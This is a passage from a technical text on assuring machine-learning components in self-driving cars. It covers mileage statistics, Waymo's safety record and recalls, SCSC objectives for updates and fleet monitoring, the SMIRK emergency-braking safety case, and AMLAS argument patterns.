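A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers must drive much farther to demonstrate it. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause D deaths, the fleet would cause about 0.8D, with a standard deviation of √(0.8D). For the gap of 0.2D to be significant at the 95% level, it must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives D ≈ 54 and a distance of about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same figure to RAND, but objects that such models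 use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters little with dozens of deaths, but it is a good reason to use exact values for the short tests in the table.

Developers can test claims about more frequent events with less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer could show a lower rate with about 4 million injury-free miles. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, light vehicles must log 50,000 test miles to reach the next phase of the state's permit process. Driving that distance without a failure supports only the claim that failures occur less than once in about 17,000 miles. The required testing can reveal a bad system, but it is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

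### What Waymo's record can and cannot show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
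| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

This means about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain this gap, since the upper 95% limit for three crashes is only 7.75. Injuries also fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, so the company did not improve its average by putting these groups at greater risk.

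An independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 supports the general result. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. For all crashes that people would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. No one can repeat the calculation for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

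The record is weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with crashes that cause serious injury. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall slightly short of the 275 million needed, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million.

Results for one city can also mislead. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, but only the Los Angeles result is strong evidence. At the human rate, 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would produce about 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles the expected number is about 10, and the chance of none is about 1 in 20,000.

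A more basic difficulty is that the calculation assumes p stays the same when routes change. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so the record provides little evidence about driving on a freeway at night or in a Chicago winter. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, likewise limits its findings to the vehicles it studied. The Route 101 incident would not have changed the crash statistics even on a surface street, since nobody crashed. The DMV acted on a hazard, and crash rates reflect hazards only after they have caused harm.

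New software changes p as well. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. With 95% confidence, its rate is below 0.3 per million miles, but that limit is higher than the human rate of 0.21. It would take about 14 million crash-free miles to show that the release was better than human drivers, and the company might replace it before then. Miles driven by earlier versions can count towards the new one only if the developer shows that the change has not made the car worse, for example by running both versions through the same simulated situations.

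Before a release goes on the road, Waymo argues in its safety case that the software is safe enough. It uses the mileage record only as a check afterwards.

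## Objectives after deployment for records, updates and monitoring

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at a particular time, so it can become false after an assessor has accepted it. The surroundings may change, for example when a city introduces a new kind of road sign. The developer may update the model, and the old test results then describe software that no car is running. People may also discover hazards that nobody thought of during development. Nine objectives deal with these changes:

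| Objective | Wording | Example in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| ARC2-1 | Relevant information is presented to interacting parties | A screen shows passengers why the car has stopped |
| ARC2-2 | Relevant information is available to support maintenance and future development | Engineers retrieve data from a junction where cars often brake hard |
| ARC2-3 | Relevant information is preserved to support post-incident analysis | A recorder survives a crash |
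| ARC2-4 | Information is managed securely | Outsiders cannot copy the trained network |
| COM3-4 | Post-incident analysis is supported | Engineers can replay the detector's last minute |
| COM2-7 | Each algorithm variant is tested appropriately | A version for countries that drive on the left |
| ARC3-1 | Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur | Tests catch an update that misses more cyclists |
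| ARC3-2 | Computation behaviour is appropriate before, during and after an adaptation | The car installs updates only while parked |
| PLT1-6 | Operational monitoring is sufficient to identify and support the mitigation of new hazards, including emerging cyber security threats | Reports reveal that cars are entering closed lanes |

### Reconstructing a decision

The Safety Critical Systems Club expects developers to update learned components more often than conventional software, partly because no data set covers every situation and partly because updates are easy to send out. They therefore need records from ordinary use as well as from incidents. To reconstruct a decision by a car's pedestrian detector, engineers would need:

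- the images and other readings that the detector received, with their times
- the exact versions of the software, the network's weights and the settings
- any data the detector had stored from earlier images, such as the path of a moving object
- any random numbers it used
- its output, and what the car did next

*Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) also proposes preserving the state of the infrastructure and other autonomous systems at the site. Engineers can then rerun the detector and compare its output with the recorded one. Small differences may remain because graphics processors do not always repeat a calculation exactly.

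The amount of storage needed depends on how far back investigators need to look. If a car produces 2 gigabytes of sensor data a minute, 30 seconds of data takes up 1 gigabyte, and 30 days of driving for ten hours a day takes up 36,000 gigabytes. The club notes that such different periods may call for different algorithms. To check whether the records are sufficient, developers can treat faults from testing as if they were incidents and try to reconstruct them.

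A platform may also fail to detect that it was involved in an accident. For example, if a car pulls out and a cyclist swerves into a kerb to avoid it, the car is undamaged and its crash sensors register nothing. A recorder that saves data only after an impact will then overwrite the evidence. The same happens with near misses. The club recommends analysing logs regularly, which means deciding how much data to record, how long to keep it, and whether to analyse it on the car or elsewhere.

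After a serious crash, rescuers need information they can understand without special tools. McDermid and Parsons say emergency services may need independent confirmation that the autonomous functions are off. In normal use, ARC2-1 covers what the platform is doing, what it will do next and why. The club advises keeping explanations short when time is critical.

The records and the model also need protection under ARC2-4. Attackers have recreated models from a limited number of queries, and other attacks expose training data, which for the diagnosis application could include patients' scans. Developers can limit each user's queries or add noise to the outputs, but both measures make the model less useful, and noise in a diagnosis could be a hazard.

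### An update from request to completion

The two adaptation objectives matter most when a developer releases updates without repeating the full engineering process, for instance every night. An update to the pedestrian detector might go through these steps:

1. The developers establish the baseline, meaning the exact version on each car. An update they tested on version 12 may not work on a car that still has version 10.
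2. They run the regression set, a collection of situations with a minimum performance for each. The update has to reach every minimum.
3. An authorised person approves the release, which guards against attackers, rogue employees and developers who skip a step.
4. The car downloads the update and waits for a safe moment, such as when it is parked with the brake on and nobody inside.
5. The car installs the update and stays where it is until an integrity check and a built-in test succeed.
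6. If either check fails, the car returns to the last version known to work, which it has kept in storage.

A busy robotaxi may rarely reach the safe moment in step 4, so it could run old software for a long time. The developer can set a deadline after which the car has to go to a depot, or give the car two copies of the architecture so that one keeps working while the other updates. The second option requires more hardware but also protects against hardware failures.

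Returning to the old version is unsafe if the update was meant to remove a serious flaw. For example, if the old detector cannot recognise a new type of barrier and the installation fails, the developer must choose between a flawed detector and an incomplete one. The club concludes that every platform needs a safe state for such cases, which for a car usually means staying parked. A less drastic option is to run the old version only where the flaw cannot cause harm, but the developer needs evidence that the restriction works.

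### Common cases, rare cases and variants

An update can improve average performance and still make a rare case worse. Suppose again that one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, and that an update changes how often the detector misses people:

| Out of a million pedestrians | Old miss rate | New miss rate | Old misses | New misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,500 people on foot | 1% | 0.8% | 9,995 | 7,996 |
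| 500 wheelchair users | 2% | 6% | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1.0% | 0.8% | 10,005 | 8,026 |

The update removes a fifth of all misses but triples them for wheelchair users. A random test set of 10,000 pedestrians would almost certainly not reveal this, because it would include so few wheelchair users. A regression set with 500 wheelchair users would reveal it, because there would be about 30 misses instead of ten.

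The club expects a structured argument, with evidence, that the developer has struck an appropriate balance, but gives no rule for what is appropriate. It suggests that safeguards in the architecture can make the argument easier, though they would help here only if they detect wheelchair users independently. The regression set covers only the rare cases that somebody thought to include, so developers have to extend it as they learn about new ones.

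COM2-7 concerns how far evidence for one variant of an algorithm carries over to another. Developers may create variants to suit local laws, or treat each update as a variant of the version before it. A new version can be wrong only on inputs where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of inputs on which the versions disagree

Developers can measure disagreement between versions on recorded images without labelling them. If the old error rate is at most 3 in 10,000 and each update changes at most 1 answer in 10,000, the error rate after ten updates is at most 13 in 10,000. The true rate may have improved, but the original tests can't show that. The club likewise says that confidence from earlier tests declines as variants accumulate, and suggests a minimal set of tests for every update. The formula also assumes that the inputs stay the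 same. A version for another country needs new tests there because the old error rate may not apply to its roads.

### Learning during use

A component that learns online keeps changing as it works, so developers cannot test each new version before it is used. They have to build limits into the learning process and assure that process before the platform enters service. For example, they can restrict which actions the component may explore, penalise risky outcomes, or make it ask a person for help. To reconstruct an old decision, they would also need to save the component's parameters regularly, because later learning overwrites them.

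The Safety Critical Systems Club says that the idea of unauthorised adaptation does not apply to online learning, because the component changes as part of its normal use. But someone could influence what the component learns, for instance by repeatedly stepping in front of a car. Developers would have to treat this as an attack on the training data under ARC1-4.

Cars that learn separately will also come to behave differently from one another. The club suggests collecting information from all the cars or a sample of them, then reproducing their behaviour in a simulator and measuring it on a standard set of scenarios.

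### Monitoring a fleet

PLT1-6 requires developers to watch for new hazards and ones they missed. If a car leaves its operational domain, it has to respond at once, perhaps by going to a safe state. If cars routinely leave the domain, the developer has to change something more basic, such as the platform's requirements or the training of its operators. Monitoring can also show whether decisions have the expected effect, for example whether the car slows down after braking. A car that behaves differently from the rest of its fleet may be faulty or under attack.

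Developers of a large fleet cannot examine every trip. If cars make 100,000 trips a week and ten involve a new hazard, a random 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. The club suggests giving priority to cars that have met unusual conditions. That makes hazards easier to find, but developers still need random samples to estimate how common they are.

### Safety performance indicators

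Monitoring helps a safety case most when developers know which claim each measurement could disprove. The American standard UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition of an SPI as a measured quantity that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim" in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Safe Autonomy, 2021) explains that how smoothly a car takes corners is not an SPI if no safety claim depends on it.

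A safety case for freeway driving might contain these claims:

| Claim | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| G1: The car is acceptably safe on freeways | Serious-injury crashes per million miles | Below the human rate |
| G2: The car does not drive in closed lanes | Entries into closed lanes | None |
| G3: The car recognises closures at least 165 metres away | Share of closures it recognises later than that | 1 in 1,000 |

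If the cars recognise 4 closures in 1,000 too late, G3 is false. G2 then loses part of its support, even if every car has stopped in time. The metric for G3 is a leading indicator because it can reveal danger before anyone is harmed, while crashes are a lagging indicator. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600.

A metric can stay within its threshold even when the claim is false. For example, a car that misses a closure may record nothing, so the miss would not affect the metric for G3. Developers could avoid this by comparing the cars' records with the highway authority's list of planned closures. Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. One of them detects losses that occurred without a breach of any lower-level indicator.

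For rare events, developers may have to look at data from the whole fleet. Safe Autonomy gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that exactly meets this rate has a 63% chance of at least one incident in that distance, but only a 2% chance of four or more. Four incidents would therefore be much better evidence against the claim than one.

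After a breach, the developer can correct the safety case, change the system or restrict its use, for example by lowering its speed or keeping it out of some areas. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says the response may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

### Safety cases that change in service

Wagner and Carlan call a safety case "live" if it receives current evidence and if software automatically identifies which claims a change affects. When a new detector replaces an old one, for example, the software would flag every claim that relies on the old detector's test results. They acknowledge that companies will need time to reach this level of rigour.

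Recent work tries to make such updates more systematic. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a process that links mathematical proofs from the design stage to monitoring in use and revisions of the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field evidence as the main source for improving a safety argument and says that the argument should never be invalid after deployment. This is hard to reconcile with UL 4600, under which a breached indicator means a claim is already false. Both can hold if the false claim is low-level and other safeguards still support the top claim while engineers make repairs. Otherwise, the developer should restrict the platform until the argument is valid again.

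Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, let confidence in a claim rise and fall during use. Their example is a detector of traffic cones, which found r = 2,334 cones in tests and missed s = 106. They divide confidence in the detector into three parts that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2) = 0.956
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2) = 0.043
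- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2) = 0.001

In a simulator, a monitor then examined ten camera frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the detector missed at least half the cones in range. Adding ten violations to s would by itself lower belief only to 0.952, even though the detector had just failed in every frame. Herd and colleagues therefore impose an immediate penalty that turns belief into disbelief. In their simulations, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly.

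The result is useful as an alarm, but it is not the probability that the claim is true, because the penalty is a design choice. The method also requires the number of cones the detector missed. A simulator can supply that number, but on a real road developers would need another source, such as people who review recorded images.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

In 2026 Waymo completed the full cycle from monitoring to update, but its cars then entered closed lanes again. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*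 (2026) reports seven more events in San Francisco in May.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 driving systems on 12 June. A software recall does not require owners to return their cars, because the company can send out a new version. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* says the cars would stay off freeways until a fix was ready. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

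Monitoring detected the problem quickly, but the response came too late to prevent the events in May. According to American Bazaar, the software may have failed to detect closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. The first cause would falsify a safety case's claim about perception and the second a claim about planning, so fixing the first might not fix the second.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered the closure on Route 101 described earlier. Waymo then filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. The remedy for closed lanes was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

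The regulator is also examining whether an earlier Waymo fix worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 17 November 2025 Waymo finished installing software meant to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, but that most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

The claim that the update has fixed the problem therefore needs its own indicator. Entries per closure encountered would be a better metric than weeks without an incident, because five of the 13 events in the June recall happened on a single day, and a month without incidents may only mean that the cars met few closures. By the calculation used earlier for error-free tests, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

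## From objectives to a safety argument in a worked example

The objectives set out what a developer should show, but an assessor has to judge a claim about one system. Automatic emergency braking is a good example because it has a single task and still needs all three levels. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system, along with its code and data. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York, so the argument below rearranges their evidence under the SCSC objectives. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for it, forbids its use in real vehicles.

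### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. Its operational domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. The camera takes ten images a second.
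3. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image. This second network compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If neither check rejects the detection, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Steps 3 and 4 form what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. Their hazard analysis found two hazards, either of which could be fatal. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake for no reason, which they call "ghost braking", and the driver cannot counteract that.

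### Claims at the three levels

The top claim could be that, within its operational domain, SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in time and brakes for other things rarely enough that the car is acceptably safe. The table breaks this into claims about the platform (P), the architecture (A) and the computation (C). A full case would cover all 44 objectives.

| Claim | Objectives | Evidence from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
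| P1: The developer has defined when the car must and must not brake | PLT1-2 | Hazard analysis workshop |
| P2: The whole system behaves as defined | PLT1-5 | 76 simulated test runs |
| P3: The driver can brake if SMIRK does not | PLT3-1 | Judgement of the workshop |
| A1: The car stays safe if the radar fails | ARC1-1 | Assumption that the car meets ISO 26262 |
| A2: Unfamiliar objects do not cause braking | ARC1-2 | The safety cage rejected every geometric shape in the tests |
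| A3: The car stays safe if the detector misses a pedestrian | ARC1-5 | Nothing beyond P3 |
| C1: The data represent the operational domain | COM1-3 | Images of eight simulated people in 616 scenarios each |
| C2: The detector rarely misses a pedestrian | COM2-1, COM2-3 | Tests by engineers who did not develop the model |
| C3: The detector answers quickly enough | COM2-2 | At most 52 milliseconds per image, with 100 available |

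Most of these claims support claims at the level above. A3 instead depends on a claim at the level above, because the architecture has no protection of its own against a missed pedestrian and relies on the driver.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect an author who splits a claim to justify the split with a "side claim". Here the side claim would be that missed pedestrians and ghost braking are the only ways SMIRK can cause harm. They also expect authors to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the support for it. For C2, evidence that the detector keeps missing one kind of person would be a rebutting defeater. The fact that every pedestrian was simulated is an undercutting defeater.

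### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three simulated adults. They kept a child, a businesswoman and a road worker for the final verification, so the detector could not succeed by memorising people. The results for images of these three were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
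| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row is a share of all images, including some without a pedestrian, so it cannot reach 100%.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row shows one that it did not meet. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The test report applied a limit of 3%, so the result of 2.3% passed even though it exceeds the written limit. An assessor would have to find out which limit the hazard analysis supports.

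The cage made false detections much rarer, and without it SMIRK would have failed that requirement. It also rejected real pedestrians, which added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of them. The three people appeared in the same scenarios, so he is in about a third of the images. SMIRK therefore missed him in more than 8% of his images at that range, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the child separately, as the "most troublesome slice of data", and found the requirements held. With the cage on, the road worker was the more troublesome case, but this was not visible in the average of 3.2%.

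For the system tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios, which they said covered every pair of values. But six people and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car.

SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios, and the tests counted each as a pass, although two ended in a collision. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and came straight towards the car, which was initially travelling at 16 metres per second and hit them at 15.99. Good brakes should have slowed the car considerably in the second or so before impact, and an assessor would want to know why the car barely slowed. Tests of the detector alone could not have revealed this problem, because the detector had worked correctly.

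### Assumptions that one level makes about another

Each level's claims depend on things that only another level can ensure. In SMIRK these include:

| Assumption | Made at | Depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians are upright | Computation | Platform | Someone has fallen in the road |
| It is clear daylight | Computation | Platform | The driver keeps going at dusk |
| The radar reports every pedestrian | Computation | Architecture | A weak radar reflection |
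| The cage rarely rejects a real person | Platform | Architecture | A road worker crosses |
| The driver is ready to brake | Architecture | Platform | The driver has come to rely on SMIRK |
| Misses rarely come in runs | Platform | Computation | The detector keeps missing the same person |

The daylight assumption shows how a safeguard can be lost during development. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. That version could not reject cones and other shapes, so they gave it only the area around each detected pedestrian. The finished cage runs only after a detection and covers only part of the image. It is therefore a poor check on whether the car has left its operational domain, and the driver now has that task.

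The radar assumption has weak support because the simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. RISE makes the much broader assumption that the development around the learned component fulfils all of ISO 26262. This is reasonable for a research project, but a carmaker would have to provide evidence for it.

A rule can also contain an assumption. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images contain. Borg and colleagues justify this on the grounds that each scenario contains only one object. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* adds 104 sequences with several pedestrians. A developer could use these to widen the operational domain, but would have to reconsider the rule as well as retrain the detector. Even with a single pedestrian, one wrong rejection makes SMIRK miss that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

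A developer can turn each such assumption into a claim at the level that can support it. For the daylight assumption, the architecture might need a light sensor and a claim under ARC1-2 that SMIRK warns the driver and switches off when it gets too dark.

### When misses come in runs

The last assumption in the table matters most for the numbers. From here on, the numbers are illustrative unless they come from SMIRK's tests. A car at 70 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 33 metres ahead, the car has half a second to spare, so missing the pedestrian in five images in a row uses up the whole margin.

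Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, the most that SMIRK's requirement allows. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five given images in a row is

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1 in 600,000

Now suppose that 1% of encounters are difficult, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and that the detector misses 90% of images in those and 6.16% in the rest. The average miss rate is the same:

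0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.0616 ≈ 0.07

But the chance of five misses in a row is now

0.01 × 0.90⁵ + 0.99 × 0.0616⁵ ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170

This is about 3,500 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the difficult 1%.

The detector's misses clustered in SMIRK's tests. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 0.13%, roughly 70 times as high.

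A tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one image to the next, can bridge short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and had a 7% chance of occurring in each image, a run of 14 would practically never happen. But if 1% of encounters are difficult and the chance of a miss in those is 90%, the chance of such a run is 0.01 × 0.90¹⁴, or about 1 in 440. The tracker almost eliminates the risk in ordinary encounters but reduces it by only about 60% in difficult ones.

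*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports the same conclusion with simulations. When a car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

A safety case therefore needs an explicit step from errors in single images to dangerous sequences. *The missing link* (2021) provides a template for this step. The formula in the template can differ between conditions, because rain, for example, may cause the same error in image after image. Multiplying 0.07 by itself five times is one such formula, and a developer who uses it has to show that the misses are independent.

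### Which objectives would reveal the difficult encounters

| Objective | Would it reveal them? |
|---|---|
| COM2-3, measuring performance | Not with the common measures at "Basic", since the average miss rate is 7% either way |
| COM2-1, functional requirements | Yes, if a requirement limits runs of misses, as SMIRK's does |
| COM1-3, data that captures the behaviour | Perhaps at "Very High", which includes a check for rare but important events |
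| COM2-5, test coverage | Yes, if the tests include such encounters and developers report each type separately |
| COM4-1 to COM5-2, software and hardware | No, because the detector is working as built |
| ARC1-2, inconsistent inputs | Only if the encounters look unfamiliar to the detector's checks |
| PLT1-5, verifying the platform | Only with enough encounters |
| PLT1-6, monitoring in use | Probably, but only once people are already at risk |

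If the system failed in 1 of every 170 encounters, developers would need about 510 test encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. SMIRK's system tests contained 50 encounters with pedestrians, which would give a chance of about one in four.

None of the objectives explicitly requires results per encounter. A developer could report an accurate average under COM2-3, test typical samples under COM1-3 and satisfy the "Basic" grade without noticing the problem. The objectives cover the right subjects, but somebody still has to recognise that harm should be counted per encounter rather than per image.

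### Tailoring the evidence

Tailoring starts from a separate criticality level for each computation, architecture and platform. The Safety Critical Systems Club expects existing scales, such as the safety integrity levels that many industries use, to work for these levels.

Under some standards, less critical components do not have to meet certain objectives. The club advises against this, because its derivation of the objectives and its comparisons with other guidance suggest that all of them are relevant at every level of criticality. The effort and the amount of evidence vary with criticality. In the 2022 edition's two-grade illustration for the computation level, "Basic" includes 24 activities and "Very High" includes 81. Each of the 19 objectives has at least one activity at "Basic".

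For many objectives, nobody yet knows exactly which techniques suit which level. The club therefore asks developers to record any plausible technique that they did not use and to explain why. The more critical the system, the stronger the explanation has to be. Borg and colleagues give several reasons of this kind:

- They did not use formal verification, because they considered it less mature than testing for a network as complex as theirs, which has about 7.5 million parameters.
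- They avoided a more elaborate measure of missed pedestrians, because a simpler one makes the safety case easier to understand.
- They left out deliberate attacks, because the automotive standard they followed excludes them.

An assessor can debate the first two reasons, which concern the value of a technique. The third would not be enough under the club's approach, because ARC1-4 applies at every criticality level.

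The right level also depends on the platform. In SMIRK, a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking, so there is a case for demanding more evidence about false detections. In a driverless car with the same detector, missed pedestrians would be much more critical because there would be no driver to brake.

### Whether a safety switch can lower the detector's level

Adding a safety switch can justify requiring only "Basic" evidence for the detector, because that grade suits a computation with a trusted monitor. This justification covers only the failures that the switch catches.

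SMIRK's cage can only reject detections, so it protects against ghost braking but makes missed pedestrians more common. At most, it could support a lower level for the detector's false detections. Even that support is weak, because the main part of the cage is another neural network, trained on the same data and no easier to assure than the detector. Borg and colleagues also had to switch the cage off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

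The system needs a different backup for pedestrians that the detector misses. The car could brake for any object that the radar finds dangerously close, without identifying it, although it would then also brake for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes. Suppose the detector fails in 1 of 170 encounters and the backup in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 170,000. But if the backup fails in a tenth of the encounters where the detector fails, both fail in 1 of 1,700. SMIRK's design would increase this dependence because it uses the camera only after the radar has found something, so a radar failure would disable both channels.

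*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) focuses on detecting the main channel's most dangerous errors, because a monitor simpler than that channel can detect only some of its errors. This is a sensible way to design a monitor, but tailoring must leave the detector at its original level for every dangerous error that the monitor cannot catch.

To justify the lower level, the developer must also find the encounters where the detector fails and show that the backup works in them. Checks on outliers and rare events would help to find these encounters, but the club's illustration requires such checks only at "Very High". A developer who drops to "Basic" as soon as a switch is in place would skip the checks that could show whether the switch is good enough. The developer should therefore do the rare-event checks first, and lower the detector's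 level only if the backup passes them.

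## Comparison with methods that prescribe the argument

The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) does not tie its objectives to any argument structure, so when SMIRK's evidence was rearranged under them, somebody still had to decide how the claims fit together. Other methods supply that structure through argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims, reasoning steps and evidence that developers fill in for their own system. The University of York has published two such methods, AMLAS for a single learned component and SACE for a whole autonomous system. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has written looser templates for Dstl.

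### AMLAS stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process with six stages, each of which has an argument pattern. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, updated it and worked through an invented example, a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs:

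1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the car needs from the component, without yet mentioning machine learning. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these needs into something machine-learning engineers can measure. Mean average precision, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections, must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.
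3. **Data.** They write requirements for the data, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models and record the reasons for their design decisions. Several candidates pass the internal tests, so they pick one with the best trade-off between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on new and deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They may also prove some properties mathematically.
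6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the car's hardware and software match what the developers assumed, and plan how to monitor the component. In the example, the car runs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

The translation in Stage 2 can easily go wrong. For a single class, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs without any false alarms but never finds the other 10%. Its score is

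1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.90

This detector meets the machine-learning requirement but misses twice as many signs as Stage 1 allows. The AMLAS requirements pattern contains a separate claim, G2.3, that the machine-learning requirements are a valid development of the original ones, so an assessor knows where to look for this mistake. The SCSC objective COM2-1 also covers functional requirements, but it does not make their translation into machine-learning requirements a separate claim with its own evidence.

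### The data pattern in full

The pattern for Stage 3 shows how much of the argument AMLAS supplies. The last column applies it to the stop-sign detector.

| Element | Text of the pattern | Support | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3.1 (goal) | The data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient | S3.1 | All three data sets |
| S3.1 (strategy) | Argue over the requirements for sufficient data | G3.2, G3.3 | Five data requirements |
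| G3.2 (goal) | The data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements | Justification report | Reasons for choosing these five |
| G3.3 (goal) | The data satisfies the data requirements | S3.2 | Checks on the images |
| S3.2 (strategy) | Argue over each type of data requirement | G3.4 to G3.7 | |
| G3.4 (goal) | The data is relevant | Validation results | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs found on UK roads |
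| G3.5 (goal) | The data is complete | Validation results | Images cover every viable combination of conditions |
| G3.6 (goal) | The data is accurate | Validation results | Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| G3.7 (goal) | The data is balanced | Validation results | Each sign in the Highway Code appears equally often |

The pattern also has context slots for the data sets, the data requirements and a log of how developers produced the data. Another slot holds the reasons for using these four types of requirement.

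Filling in the slots of a prescribed argument takes work. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions with three or four values each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though not all are viable. In their hypothetical example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

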